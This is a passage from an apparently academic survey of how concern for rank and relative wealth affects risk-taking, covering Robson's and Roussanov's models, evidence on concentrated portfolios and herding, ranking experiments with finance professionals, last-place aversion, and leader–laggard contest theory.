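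Competition for mates is an earlier case of the same kind. In *The Evolution of Attitudes to Risk* (1996), Robson considered societies in which a rich man can have several wives. In such societies, a man's wealth relative to other men's determines how many partners he attracts, so a man who would otherwise have none may gain from a very risky bet. Hopkins interprets this as a difference in prizes, because where polygyny is possible, men compete over a wider range of outcomes than women do. Strict monogamy narrows the range and should make men more cautious.

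### When being behind is measured in money

In all these models, falling behind depends only on rank. The economist Oded Stark has worked extensively with relative deprivation, a measure that also depends on how much richer others are. It is the share of the group who are richer than a person, multiplied by how much richer they are on average. Among the five neighbours who own $20,000 to $100,000, two-fifths are richer than the middle one, by $30,000 on average, so the middle neighbour's relative deprivation is $12,000.

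Measuring status by relative deprivation instead of rank can reverse the prediction about risk. If utility is u(w) minus λ times relative deprivation, its curvature is u″(w) − λf(w), whereas with a taste for rank it was u″(w) + λf′(w). The density f(w) therefore always discourages gambling when people care about relative deprivation. Each dollar gained narrows the gap to everyone still ahead, but fewer people remain ahead as the person rises, so the next dollar brings less relief. Someone with a dense crowd just above them would gamble if they cared about rank, but would be especially cautious if they cared about relative deprivation.

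People who dislike deprivation in this proportional way refuse every fair gamble. Those near the bottom may still need less compensation for taking a risk than they would if they ignored other people, because each dollar gained narrows the gap to almost everybody. They would accept a fair gamble only if each further dollar of shortfall hurt less than the one before.

The two motives also affect the appeal of long shots differently. Suppose the richest neighbour becomes a millionaire, and the middle neighbour can buy a ticket that would raise their wealth to $500,000. The ticket is now less attractive to someone who cares about rank, because it no longer leads to first place, but more attractive to someone who cares about deprivation. Winning would previously have removed a deprivation of $12,000, whereas now it would reduce deprivation by $92,000, from $192,000 to $100,000.

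### Evidence on the rival predictions

Hopkins wanted to explain why people in more unequal countries are more willing to take risks. The finding comes from the survey that Falk, Becker and colleagues (2015) describe in *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*. Interviewers gave each person a series of hypothetical choices between a sure payment and an even chance of a fixed sum or nothing, and asked them to rate their own willingness to take risks. A country's average on the combined measure correlates at 0.32 with its Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The correlation covers only 50 of the 76 countries, and inequality accounts for about a tenth of the variation in willingness to take risks between them.

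The correlation cannot show that inequality causes risk-taking. Risk-taking may instead cause inequality, because some gambles succeed and others fail, as all the models in this section imply. Danger may also make people more willing to take risks. Falk and colleagues found that people were also more willing to take risks in countries with shorter life expectancy and weaker labour protection, and those conditions could affect attitudes to risk even if people did not care about rank.

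The correlation between gambling and wealth inequality also cannot show whether Hopkins or his predecessors are right. His model implies a positive correlation if countries differ mainly in their prizes, because those with wider prize gaps have more gambling and end up with more unequal wealth. It implies a negative correlation if countries differ mainly in starting wealth. A proper test would need a separate measure of the prizes. Hopkins suggests marriage customs, which change slowly and which most people have to take as given.

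Falk and colleagues also found that women are more risk-averse than men in almost all the cultures they surveyed. Robson's account of competition for mates would predict this, but so would many other explanations. The evidence for Robson's account would be stronger if the difference were larger where men can have several wives.

Studies of individuals bear more directly on the predictions about who gambles. Hopkins cites a 2008 laboratory experiment in which people bought more lottery tickets when they perceived their incomes as relatively low. That supports the prediction about people at the bottom, although feeling poor could encourage gambling through deprivation as well as through concern for rank. *Relative status regulates risky decision making about resources in men* (2008) offers some evidence on near-equals. It found that men trying to recover a loss were more likely to choose a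 risky option over a safe one with the same average outcome when they thought that others of equal status were watching and judging them. However, an audience of equals differs from a narrow distribution of wealth, and the result may not apply when people aren't trying to recover a loss.

| Who gambles most | Which models predict it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The middle | Robson, when the crowd thickens towards the middle; Becker and colleagues, when incomes cluster there | Lottery sales point to lower incomes, but they leave out risky careers and businesses |
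| The bottom | Hopkins, when the worst prizes are poor enough | Lottery sales and the ticket experiment agree, though neither isolates rank |
| Near-equals | Robson, Becker and colleagues, and Ray and Robson; Hopkins only if prizes stay far apart | The experiment with men offers indirect support; the cross-country correlation points the other way, but prizes are unmeasured |

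## Why rank concern favours private risks over shared ones

In the models so far, each gambler tosses their own coin. This matters because a gamble changes ranks only if it turns out differently for different people. In Robson's example, the person who owns 1.5 accepts a coin toss to win or lose 0.5. Suppose instead that one coin decides for everybody, and all wealth rises by a third on heads and falls by a third on tails. This person still ends up with 2 or 1, but everyone's rank stays the same. The expected gain of 0.125 from rank disappears and the loss of 0.059 from riskier wealth remains, so the person refuses.

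A private risk affects one actor and can change ranks, while a shared risk, such as a recession or, at the extreme, a disaster that kills everyone, affects the whole comparison group together and leaves its order unchanged. Most investments carry both kinds of risk. A shop's takings, for example, depend on the owner's judgement and the state of the economy. Whether a risk is shared depends on who is exposed to it. A stock-market crash doesn't change ranks if everyone holds the same proportion of their wealth in shares, but would change them in a group where only one member owns any.

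### Roussanov's model

Roussanov (2010), in *Diversification and Its Discontents*, used this distinction to explain why many rich American households keep much of their wealth in a single private business. Such businesses earn about as much on average as the stock market and are far riskier, so standard portfolio theory advises against holding so much in one of them. In a one-period version of the model, a person's utility is

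U = W^(1−γ)/(1−γ) + η W̄^(1−γ) × (W/W̄)

Here W is the person's wealth, W̄ is average wealth, γ is the strength of ordinary risk aversion and η is the weight on status. The first term is the usual concave utility. The second is status, which Roussanov measures as wealth divided by the average because this is simpler to work with than rank. The factor W̄^(1−γ) keeps the two terms in balance as a society grows richer. An extra dollar is then worth

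U_W = W^(−γ) + η W̄^(−γ)

The first part falls as the person gets richer. The second depends only on how rich other people are, and it falls as they get richer because a dollar becomes a smaller fraction of the average.

A private loss reduces W alone, so it raises only the first part. Relative risk aversion reflects how much extra return a person demands for a risk of a given proportional size. For a private risk it equals γ/(1 + ηs^γ), where s is the person's wealth as a multiple of the average. A shared loss reduces W and W̄ in the same proportion and raises both parts, so relative aversion to shared risk is γ. If γ is 10 and η is 1, everyone's aversion to shared risk is 10, while aversion to private risk is 9.0 for someone with 80% of average wealth, 5 for someone at the average and 1.4 for someone 20% above it.

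Aversion to private risk never reaches zero in this model, so nobody accepts a fair gamble, unlike Robson's gamblers. People still want payment for bearing a private risk, but they settle for less.

In Roussanov's model, the rich accept the lowest returns on private risks because status is a luxury, which matters more relative to consumption as a person gets richer. Bricker, Krimmel and Ramcharan (2020) found in *Signaling Status* that households that are rich relative to their census tract spend more on high-status cars and borrow more. This offers some support for Roussanov's assumption about status, but it doesn't show that status affects how those households invest.

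The utility function is suited to modelling investment choices, where each person takes everyone else's wealth as given, but it is a poor guide to what people would want for society. For example, with γ at 10 and η at 1, a person of average wealth would gain utility if everyone, including that person, lost 1% of their wealth.

### Concentrated portfolios and how well the model fits

Suppose everyone starts equally rich and can choose only between a common investment and a private one with the same odds. Investors who ignore status put half their money in each. Roussanov (2009), in *Internet Appendix to “Diversification and its Discontents”*, proves that investors who care about status put more than half in the private one, and that this share rises the more they care about status but never reaches 100%. Each person also wants less of the common investment when others put more into it.

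Wanting wealth for its own sake would not make people favour private risks over shared ones. In a model by the economist Christopher Carroll, people value absolute wealth as a luxury, so the rich take more risk. But they diversify, because they have no reason to prefer private risks.

To fit the full model to data, Roussanov assumed that a private business earns the same average return as shares but is three times as volatile. He then chose γ = 14 and η = 1 to match two averages from the 2001 Survey of Consumer Finances, which covers American households. Households with risky assets held 28% of their wealth in them, compared with 26% in the model. Their largest single holding made up 18% of that amount, compared with 17% in the model. A model without status, fitted to the same data, puts only 9% in the private asset. Roussanov did not fit the model to the differences between richer and poorer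 households, so those differences are a better test of it. The survey figures below cover all stockholders.

| Wealth group | Risky share of assets, survey | Risky share of assets, model | Largest holding as share of risky assets, survey | Private asset as share of risky assets, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 19% | 24% | 14% | 15% |
| 50th to 90th percentile | 26% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
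| 90th to 95th | 44% | 27% | 20% | 17% |
| 95th to 99th | 52% | 62% | 27% | 42% |
| Top 1% | 63% | 98% | 37% | 83% |

The model predicts the right direction, but its two shares barely change below the 95th percentile and then rise sharply, while those in the survey rise gradually. Roussanov notes that the gap at the top nearly closes if one counts every risky asset that households hold directly, which is 77% of the top group's risky assets. That count favours the model, because someone with a business, two rental properties and a dozen stocks is partly diversified.

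The model fits poorer business owners less well. Only 8% of households in the bottom half have a business or another concentrated holding, but these households keep about 90% of their risky assets in the largest one. When Roussanov required owners to put at least a fifth of their total assets into the business, almost no one outside the richest 5% in the model chose to own one. He suggests that some poorer owners have projects that do well when the stock market does badly, or that offer an unusual chance of a very large gain.

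If the rich bear large private risks, they should also lose their places at the top often. In the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows American families over time, a third of the households in the top 1% had dropped out of it ten years later. With γ set at 10 instead of 14 for this comparison, Roussanov's model gives 24%, and the model without status gives 5%. The fit is poor lower down, where 32% of the households between the 90th and 95th percentiles were still there after ten years, compared with 79% in Roussanov's model.

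A concentrated portfolio is weak evidence of status concern by itself. Outside investors often want owners to keep a large stake so that the owners work hard, and a business is difficult to sell in pieces. A successful business also comes to dominate its owner's wealth without the owner choosing to concentrate it. Other economists point to overconfidence, or to a preference for familiar investments. Roussanov expects that a full explanation will combine several of these causes with status.

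### Getting ahead and keeping up

Roussanov's result depends on how other people's wealth affects the value of an extra dollar of one's own. A person wants to "get ahead of the Joneses" if the extra dollar is worth less when others are richer (U_WW̄ < 0), and to "keep up with the Joneses" if it is worth more (U_WW̄ > 0). Most earlier finance models assumed that people want to keep up.

Suppose two people have $100,000 each, and one has put it all into an investment that is equally likely to turn it into $180,000 or $50,000. The other can keep cash, make a separate investment with the same odds, or copy the first so both win or lose together. Let w be the second person's wealth and r the rival's, in units of $100,000. Someone with utility ln w + w/r wants to get ahead, and someone with utility ln(w − r/4) wants to keep up. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

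| Motive | Keep cash | Invest separately | Copy the rival | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own wealth only, ln w | 0 | −0.053 | −0.053 | Cash |
| Getting ahead, ln w + w/r | 1.278 | 1.417 | 0.947 | Separate investment |
| Keeping up, ln(w − r/4) | −0.366 | −0.790 | −0.340 | Copy |

A person who wants to get ahead of the rival and one who wants to keep up will both take a risk they would otherwise refuse, but they take different risks. For the person who wants to get ahead, money is most useful when the rival has lost, but copying the rival means losing at the same time. For the person who wants to keep up, the worst outcome is having $50,000 while the rival has $180,000, and copying the rival prevents this.

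If both people want to keep up with each other, copying can leave them both worse off. If both held cash, each would have a utility of −0.288 and neither would want to invest. Once one invests, the other does better by copying, and both end up at −0.340.

A pure taste for rank can favour either private or shared risks, depending on how wealth is distributed. Suppose everyone else's wealth rises by the same small amount while one person's stays the same. If the density of people rises with wealth around that person, there are now fewer people near their level, so an extra dollar overtakes fewer people than before. Extra wealth then improves their rank less when others are richer, so they prefer private risks, which give them a chance to get ahead. Above the peak of the distribution, there are now more people near their level, so an extra dollar overtakes more of them and the person prefers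 shared risks, which help them keep up. The rising density that makes people gamble in Robson's model therefore also makes them prefer private risks to shared ones. But in his triangular society the rich would take the same risks as one another, whereas in Roussanov's model they have the strongest preference for private risks.

### Herding from fear of falling behind

The economists Peter DeMarzo, Ron Kaniel and Ilan Kremer developed the keeping-up case in three theoretical papers between 2004 and 2008. The people in their models care only about their own consumption, not about status, but they have to compete with their neighbours for scarce goods, so what they can afford depends on how rich the neighbours are. DeMarzo told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), "Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich." If a whole street has made money on technology shares, a family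 that kept its savings in the bank may no longer be able to buy a house there.

DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer's *Diversification as a public good* shows that people concerned about rank may herd into risky portfolios even when the economy as a whole carries no risk, and that this is Pareto inefficient. In *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, investors put so much money into a risky new technology that its expected return may become negative. *Relative wealth concerns and financial bubbles* extends the argument to bubbles. Investors are afraid to trade against the crowd, so they stay in a bubble that will probably burst. In all three papers, people take on a shared risk they could have avoided, because they fear a shared loss less than missing a gain that everyone else enjoys.

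Roussanov suggests that the same person could try both to keep up with the neighbours and to get ahead in the nation. Such a person would buy the shares that the neighbours buy. If those shares are in local companies, the risk is shared within the town but mostly private at the national level.

### Tests on investors and in the laboratory

In *Trading for Status*, Hong, Jiang and Zhao (2012) used China's uneven growth to test whether investors trade to keep up with others. They measured concern for status in each province by income, internet searches for luxury brands and the surplus of men, who compete for wives. They compared trading in small companies, whose shares mostly attract local investors, with trading in large companies based in the same places. The relative turnover of small stocks was about 0.38 standard deviations higher in the richest tier of provinces than in the poorest,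 and the effect was stronger after 2004. A later version by Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2014) added evidence from brokerage accounts and stock message boards.

The finding is consistent with a desire to keep up with neighbours but does not rule out a desire to get ahead of them. Neighbours can trade local shares heavily without holding the same portfolios. Hong and colleagues also concede that investors who want to get ahead might trade local shares because they know them best.

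Evidence on chief executives fits Roussanov better. In *Status, Marriage, and Managers' Attitudes to Risk*, Roussanov and Savor found that firms with unmarried chief executives have more volatile share prices and invest more aggressively, and that these executives do not react to increases in private risk. The effects are weaker among older executives. They remain when Roussanov and Savor use differences in state divorce laws to account for the possibility that bolder people are less likely to marry. The explanation they test is competition for a prize, a spouse, rather than a taste for rank itself.

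Haruvy's *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets* found larger bubbles in laboratory markets when traders learned the highest payoff in their market than when they learned the lowest. DeMarzo and colleagues' theory would predict this, but Haruvy points out that learning the top payoff may also make people see their own result as a loss and gamble to recover it.

Seeing what others hold can also make investors more careful. In the experiment in *Peer effects and risk sharing in experimental asset markets*, information about peers' portfolios improved diversification and reduced total risk exposure by 36%. *Good peers, good apples?* found that investors who joined a brokerage on a friend's recommendation tended to buy the same funds as the friend and ended up better diversified than the average investor. These investors may have been taking advice, so similar portfolios don't prove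 that people fear falling behind.

Insurance offers a more direct comparison, because the same loss can strike one person or a whole group. In an experiment by Friedl and two co-authors, participants paid more to insure against private losses than shared ones. This fits a fear of falling behind, since an uninsured private loss leaves a person poorer than everyone else. If people want to get ahead, they should instead pay less to insure against private losses. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the finding extends to rare catastrophic losses.

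Insurance can create differences between neighbours. Index insurance pays farmers when a whole district suffers, for instance from drought, so it covers only shared risks. *Basis risk, social comparison, perceptions of fairness and demand for insurance* (2025) describes an experiment with Ethiopian farmers on a policy that also covers losses on a single farm. This policy removes more risk, but it can pay one farmer and not a neighbour, and the researchers wanted to know whether jealousy would put people off buying it.

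## Experiments that show people their rank

An unpaid ranking tests concern for rank most directly, because people who gamble to climb it cannot be after a prize. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports such tests with 432 students and 657 finance professionals who regularly made investment decisions at work.

### An unpaid league table

In the main experiment, 252 professionals played an investment game in groups of six. In each of eight rounds, they divided their money between a safe asset, which returned 1.5%, and a risky one, which returned 3.6% on average with a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could borrow at the safe rate to put up to twice their wealth into the risky asset. Professionals started with €90 and students with €30, and one player in five received their final balance in cash.

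Players in the baseline condition learned nothing about each other. In the ranking condition, they saw an anonymous table of everyone's wealth and place after each round, but their pay still depended only on their own balance. The third condition was a tournament with the same table. According to an early draft (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2016), the bottom half earned nothing in the tournament, and the earnings of the top half depended on their place.

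Professionals who had fallen behind took significantly more risk when they saw a ranking that did not affect their pay than they did in the baseline. Adding pay based on rank did little to change how their risk-taking varied with their rank. Students who were behind took more risk only when they were paid by rank.

Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2021), in *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, used the same data to estimate the size of the effect. For each place lower in the unpaid ranking, professionals put another 5.1% of their wealth into the risky asset. The five places between first and last make a difference of about 25 percentage points, although Lindner and colleagues describe it as more than 30. Their estimates imply that the player in first place invested about 91% of their wealth and the player in last place about 117%, compared with an average of 97% in the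 baseline. On average, professionals invested 7 points more in the ranking condition than in the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance.

The risky asset paid more on average than the safe one, so professionals who became less cautious when they were behind would not necessarily accept a bet with no expected profit. The stakes were also small. Those who received a payout got €112 on average, while the professionals' average salary was about €76,500 a year. Someone with €100,000 and logarithmic utility would pay only a fifth of a cent to avoid a coin toss for €20, so even a slight interest in rank could outweigh their aversion to the risk. The same interest might have no effect on whether professionals would gamble their savings.

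Players who rank low have usually had poor returns, so they may have been taking risks to recover a loss. Students who saw no ranking during the game also took more risk after losing money. But Lindner and colleagues estimated the effect of rank while holding each player's own return fixed. The baseline groups also received the same sequence of asset returns as the groups that saw the table, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

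The table might also have influenced players by giving them information. The risky asset paid more on average, so the leaders would often have been those who had invested most in it. Players at the bottom could have copied them to earn more. Students saw the same kind of table and reacted much less, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Kirchler and colleagues found the same effect of rank among male and female professionals. It persisted when they described the choices as abstract lotteries instead of investments, and when they reminded participants of their private lives instead of their jobs. They also report that it held when participants invested for a family member as well as themselves, but that test had only 48 participants and the result was marginally significant.

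Professionals may well care more than students about an unpaid rank, but these two samples do not establish it. Students invested 1.6 points more for each place lower, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Professionals invested 5.1 points more, but the difference between the two groups (3.4 points, calculated from unrounded figures) has a standard error of about 2.1, so it is not significant at the 5% level either.

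### Naming the winner or the loser

Because the ranking was anonymous, it could affect only how players saw themselves. To make reputation matter too, Lindner and colleagues told some groups in advance that the experimenters would announce either the winner or the loser to everyone in the room after the last round. Pay still depended only on each player's own wealth. The full comparison includes the earlier data and covers 864 students and 330 professionals. The table gives the average share of wealth they put into the risky asset.

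| What players saw during the game | Announcement at the end | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | None | 74% | 97% |
| No ranking | Loser | 82% | Not tested |
| No ranking | Winner | 91% | Not tested |
| Private ranking | None | 79% | 105% |
| Private ranking | Loser | 91% | 101% |
| Private ranking | Winner | 105% | 96% |

Announcing the winner made students take significantly more risk, whether or not they could see the ranking during the game. Announcing the loser had a smaller effect, which was significant only when students could also see the ranking. When students had both a ranking and an announcement, they invested 4.4 points more for each place lower they ranked, close to the figure for professionals. The announcements did not significantly change how much professionals invested on average.

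Lindner and colleagues suggest that professionals have absorbed their industry's competitive values and no longer need an audience. For students, the announcement is closer to a prize for rank than to a test of the taste for rank itself, because it gives the winner public credit that students at the same university might value after they leave the laboratory.

The larger response to announcing the winner also suggests that people care more about coming first than about avoiding last place. Shechter and Hardisty reached a similar conclusion in *Preferences for rank in competition*, which asked more than 3,000 people about imaginary contests. People were willing to gamble when in second place but cautious when second to last. Dropping from first to second also reduced their utility more than dropping into last place. The choices were hypothetical, and a contest may draw more attention to first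 place than a comparison of incomes does.

### Last-place aversion

*Last-Place Aversion* (Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues, 2013) argues instead that people especially dislike being at the bottom. Its lottery experiment avoids the problem of recent losses because a computer assigned the ranks at random. In each round, six players received different balances, from $1.75 to $3.00 in steps of 25 cents, and saw everyone's position. Each chose between a sure 13 cents and a lottery with a 75% chance of winning 50 cents and a 25% chance of losing $1. Apart from rounding, the two options had the same average payoff. The computer drew each player's result separately, so the risk was private, and assigned new balances before the next round.

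The 84 players chose the lottery 59% of the time. Those in last place chose it about 13 percentage points more often than the others, while players in first to fifth place hardly differed from one another. Expected utility theory normally predicts the opposite, because people tend to become more willing to take a given risk as they get richer.

Players at the bottom had another reason to gamble, since they could not fall further. If the other balances stay fixed and a tie counts as half a place, the lottery lowers the first-place player by 0.9 places on average and raises the last-place player by 1.1. The expected change improves at every step down the ranking. Someone who valued every place equally would therefore be most willing to gamble at the bottom, even without a special dislike of being last.

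When Kuziemko and colleagues controlled for the expected change in rank, the last-place effect fell to 11 points and was significant only at the 10% level. When they allowed risk-taking to change steadily with rank, the effect was 10 points and not quite significant at that level. Risk-taking was flat from first to fifth place, which favours last-place aversion over a general taste for rank, but the experiment was too small to separate the two firmly.

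In a second version, the players kept their balances from round to round. Those in fifth place then gambled as often as those in sixth, which looks more like a dislike of low rank in general. In rounds where the last-place player could not have caught the fifth-place player even by winning, the players near the bottom did not gamble more than the others. This is good evidence that they gambled out of concern for rank and not simply because they had less money.

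A higher rank in these lotteries always came with a larger balance, and balances determined pay. Kirchler and colleagues object that the players may have been responding to money instead of rank. The same objection applies to their own table that paid nothing for rank, because it also ranked players by the wealth that determined their pay. The money at stake was tiny in the lottery experiment, where one player per session received the balance from one randomly chosen round.

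In another experiment, which involved no risk, Kuziemko and colleagues separated rank from players' own money. Players whose balances were $1 apart had to give an extra $2 to the person just above or just below them. Giving it to the person below cost the giver no money but dropped them one place. Most gave to the person below, but in groups of six the player in second-to-last place did so less than 60% of the time, compared with over 80% for players in the top half.

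The evidence from replications is mixed. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) retested one main finding from each of 18 papers, including the one on last-place aversion. The samples were large enough to give at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, and 11 of the 18 findings held up. The *Last-Place Aversion* entry in FORRT's online record of replications lists this paper's replication as a failure. Since the study tested only one finding per paper, the failure cannot count against both the lottery and the giving experiment.

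*Last word not yet spoken* (Martinangeli and Windsteiger, 2020) repeated the giving experiment and again found no last-place aversion. It did find last-place aversion when players kept the same rank throughout, along with a general dislike of changes in the ranking. Perhaps people care little about a rank that lasts only one round. If so, experiments that reshuffle ranks understate the effect of rank in a neighbourhood or profession, where it changes slowly.

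### Gambling with a client's money

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel adapted the lottery for professionals, with larger stakes. Six players received between $31.50 and $54, and each chose between a sure $2.25 and a lottery with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. The computer again assigned ranks at random, so the players at the bottom had not lost any money in the game.

In *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020) then tested whether professionals would take the same risks for someone else. They recruited 32 clients who put up their own money and agreed in writing to bear any losses. Of the 805 American professionals in this online experiment, 604 invested for these clients and the rest for themselves. The regressions imply that the following shares would choose the lottery.

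| Whose money, and how the professional was paid | In first place | In last place |
|---|---|---|
| Own money | 45% | 67% |
| Client's money, with the same payoff as the client | 47% | 62% |
| The same, with a reminder about the client on the decision screen | 53% | 66% |
| Client's money, with the reminder and a fixed $45 | 58% | 62% |

Rank significantly affected the professionals' choices in the first three conditions but not under flat pay. A smaller experiment with 160 professionals in a mobile laboratory also found an effect of rank when pay depended on results and no significant effect when it was flat.

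The evidence does not yet establish that flat pay removes the effect of rank. In the online experiment, the effect was significantly weaker under flat pay than when professionals invested their own money. But the effect did not differ significantly between the last two rows of the table, which differ only in how the professional was paid. Kirchler and colleagues therefore call the evidence tentative. The gap in risk-taking between first and last also narrowed mainly because those ahead took more risk, rather than because those behind took less. Flat pay may simply have made professionals careless with other people's money.

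A pure taste for rank should still affect choices under flat pay, because the professionals could still see the ranking on the screen. If the effect really is weaker under flat pay, professionals may care about rank mainly when it affects their own pay. Alternatively, they may not have seen a ranking of their clients' balances as a ranking of themselves.

Kirchler and colleagues argue that regulatory limits on bonuses may be ineffective as long as professionals also compete for rank. But their results with flat pay suggest that changing how people are paid might also weaken that competition.

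The professionals' own attitude to financial risk was a better predictor of their choices than how much risk they thought the client would accept, which made no difference. Clients might not mind this if they enjoyed being ahead as much as their advisers did, so Kirchler and colleagues surveyed 1,349 people about their concern for relative performance. Asked how important it was to be the best at what they do, finance professionals averaged 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 for the general public, 5.1 for academics and 6.1 for professional athletes. Finance may attract competitive people or make people more competitive, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two. Either way, the results for professionals are a poor guide to how the average person would respond to an unpaid ranking.

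### Low rank or less money

Random assignment removes the problem of past losses, but low-ranked players still get less money, so they may be responding to the dollar gap instead of their rank. In *Skill, effort, luck*, Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2022) first examined whether it matters how people get their rank. When rank reflected effort or skill, people in third place took 17 percentage points more risk than people in first. The difference was significantly smaller when rank reflected luck. This fits the idea that people want a high rank because it reflects well on them, and it suggests that experiments with random ranks understate the effect of earned rank.

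In a later version, Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2024) added an experiment that separated people's ranks from the amounts of money they started with. The distribution of money affected risk-taking, while explicit ranks mattered less. Other experimenters had generally assumed that unequal starting amounts work like a ranking. If they do not, part of the apparent taste for rank in the lottery experiments is a response to being poorer than others. Robson's model depends on people caring about their place in the order, whereas a dislike of dollar gaps can make them more cautious, as with relative deprivation.

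### The kind of gamble people choose

People who are behind may also prefer a different kind of risk, without necessarily taking more of it. Suppose one asset has a 10% chance of gaining $9 and a 90% chance of losing $1, while another has a 10% chance of losing $9 and a 90% chance of gaining $1. Both break even on average and have the same standard deviation, but the first is positively skewed, like a lottery ticket, and the second is negatively skewed. A person who is $5 behind a rival with a fixed balance can catch up only by choosing the first. A person who is 50 cents ahead would keep the lead nine times out of ten with the second asset but only one time in ten with the first.

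Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler tested this choice with students in 2014. According to a summary by Kirchler and colleagues, those who were behind invested mostly in positively skewed assets, and those who were ahead mainly chose negatively skewed ones. The assets had almost the same average return and variance, so the experiment could not show whether being behind makes people take more risk overall.

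The result also complicates the finding that students ignore an unpaid ranking. The risky asset in the later investment game had symmetric returns, so students could respond to their rank only by changing how much they invested. A student who wanted a small chance of a very large gain could get one only by borrowing to invest more, which carried an equal chance of a very large loss.

The preferred skew should also depend on the size of the gap. Someone only 50 cents behind would overtake the rival nine times out of ten with the negatively skewed asset, so they would have no reason to buy a long shot.

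## Leaders who play safe and laggards who gamble

A prize for finishing first makes people's appetite for risk depend on their position, even if they have no taste for rank. Consider two competitors near the end of a contest for a single prize, with the leader one unit ahead. Each can add a random amount to their score. The two amounts are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero, and each competitor can choose any standard deviation from 0 to 1. If the leader chooses a and the laggard chooses b, the final gap averages one unit in the leader's favour and has a standard deviation of √(a² + b²). The leader therefore wins with probability

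Φ(1 / √(a² + b²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable falls below a point z standard deviations above its average.

The leader does best by taking no risk, whatever the laggard does. If the laggard takes full risk, the leader wins 84% of the time by taking none and 76% by also taking full risk. The laggard always does better with more risk. If the leader takes no risk, the laggard wins 2% of the time at half risk and 16% at full risk.

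Neither competitor's attitude to risk affects these choices. The only outcomes are winning and losing, so cautious and bold people both maximise their chance of winning, as would someone who wanted first place for its own sake. The size of a defeat doesn't matter either, so a laggard will accept bets that lose on average. Even if taking full risk lowered the laggard's result by half a unit on average, they would win 7% of the time, and they would have no chance without it.

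These figures assume private risks, meaning risks that the leader and the laggard don't share. If the leader could copy the laggard's bet exactly, both scores would rise or fall together and the leader would always win. The laggard can therefore overtake only by taking a private risk, which is why a leader who has to take some risk prefers a shared one.

*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* extends the rule to contests with several rounds, handicaps or a fixed target. A contestant in a weak position should maximise variability and one in a strong position should minimise it, although an intermediate level is sometimes best.

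### Why a leader may have to gamble too

The leader in this example can play safe because the laggard can take only limited risk. Suppose instead that the leader has 100 chips, the laggard has 50, and the laggard can make any series of fair bets. If the leader stops at 100, the laggard can keep betting until they have either 101 chips or none, and will win almost half the time.

*Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) analyses contests of this kind. Each player sees only their own chips, whose number fluctuates at random, and decides when to stop. A player who reaches zero is out, and the highest final total wins. In equilibrium, the leader gambles so that their final total is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200. A laggard who stops with x chips then wins with probability x/200. Because this probability is proportional to x, no fair bet can improve the laggard's chances,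 which are 25% with 50 chips, half what they would be if the leader didn't gamble.

The laggard bets until they have either caught up with the leader's 100 chips or lost everything, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A laggard who catches up then gambles as the leader does. The laggard still takes more risk than the leader, but the leader no longer plays safe.

If both players start with 100 chips, both gamble over the range from 0 to 200. Neither can simply stop, for the same reason that equality is unstable in Robson's model, although these players want a prize rather than rank itself.

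Players in these contests also accept losing bets, and their losses are greatest when the odds are only somewhat unfavourable. They stop almost at once if the odds are very poor, and if the odds are nearly fair they carry on for a long time but lose little on each bet. Seel and Strack apply this result to fund managers who gamble with their investors' money to win a bonus. A slightly unprofitable market can cost the investors more than a very unprofitable one.

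Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, tested the model on 240 students. Each watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, and chose when to stop it. In the contest, students were paired, and the one with the higher final number won €1.50. In a version without a rival, a student's chance of winning the same prize was their final number divided by 30. Because the number tended to fall, stopping immediately gave the best chance of winning in that version.

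| Chance that each move was upward | Predicted average in the contest | Actual average in the contest | Actual average without a rival | Share who did not stop at once: contest / no rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 14.54 | 14.69 | 14.24 | 96% / 95% |
| 47.0% | 13.71 | 12.86 | 12.73 | 82% / 79% |
| 33.8% | 14.53 | 14.70 | 14.36 | 26% / 36% |

The contest results follow the predicted pattern, with the largest losses at the middle odds. But students gambled nearly as much without a rival, so the contest cannot have been the main reason they gambled. Embrey and colleagues suggest that some students liked taking risks. At the worst odds, the contest may have discouraged gambling, though this was clear only among students who had played without a rival first.

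The two students in each pair started level, so this experiment could not compare leaders with laggards. Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka made that comparison in 2010 by giving one player a head start. According to Embrey and colleagues, the laggards tended to take higher risks, as the theory predicts.

### Research races

Seel and Strack's players cannot see each other's totals, but rival firms often have some idea of who is ahead. In Cabral (2003), *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, two firms in an endless race choose between a steady technology and an erratic one. Under certain conditions, the leader chooses the steady one and the laggard chooses the erratic one.

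Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, model two players who continuously adjust their risk. The players control how much the gap between them fluctuates but not its average direction, and each earns an income that depends on their current lead or deficit. Patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. Seel and Strack add that in this model, both players take risks in a close race, and the leader switches to the safe option only once their lead passes a threshold.

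A laggard may also choose a worse project in order to differ from the leader. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, firms decide how to allocate a fixed research budget. Suppose the leader is one unit ahead and takes the most promising path, whose result has a standard deviation of 1. A laggard who took the same path would get the same result and certainly lose. On an independent path with the same standard deviation but an average result half a unit worse, the laggard would win 14% of the time, but the leader's expected advantage would grow from one unit to one and a half. Cabral calls this tendency for leads to widen "increasing dominance".

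Firms that differ in how much they invest may follow the same pattern. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) models a two-stage innovation race in which the leader invests more and the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path.

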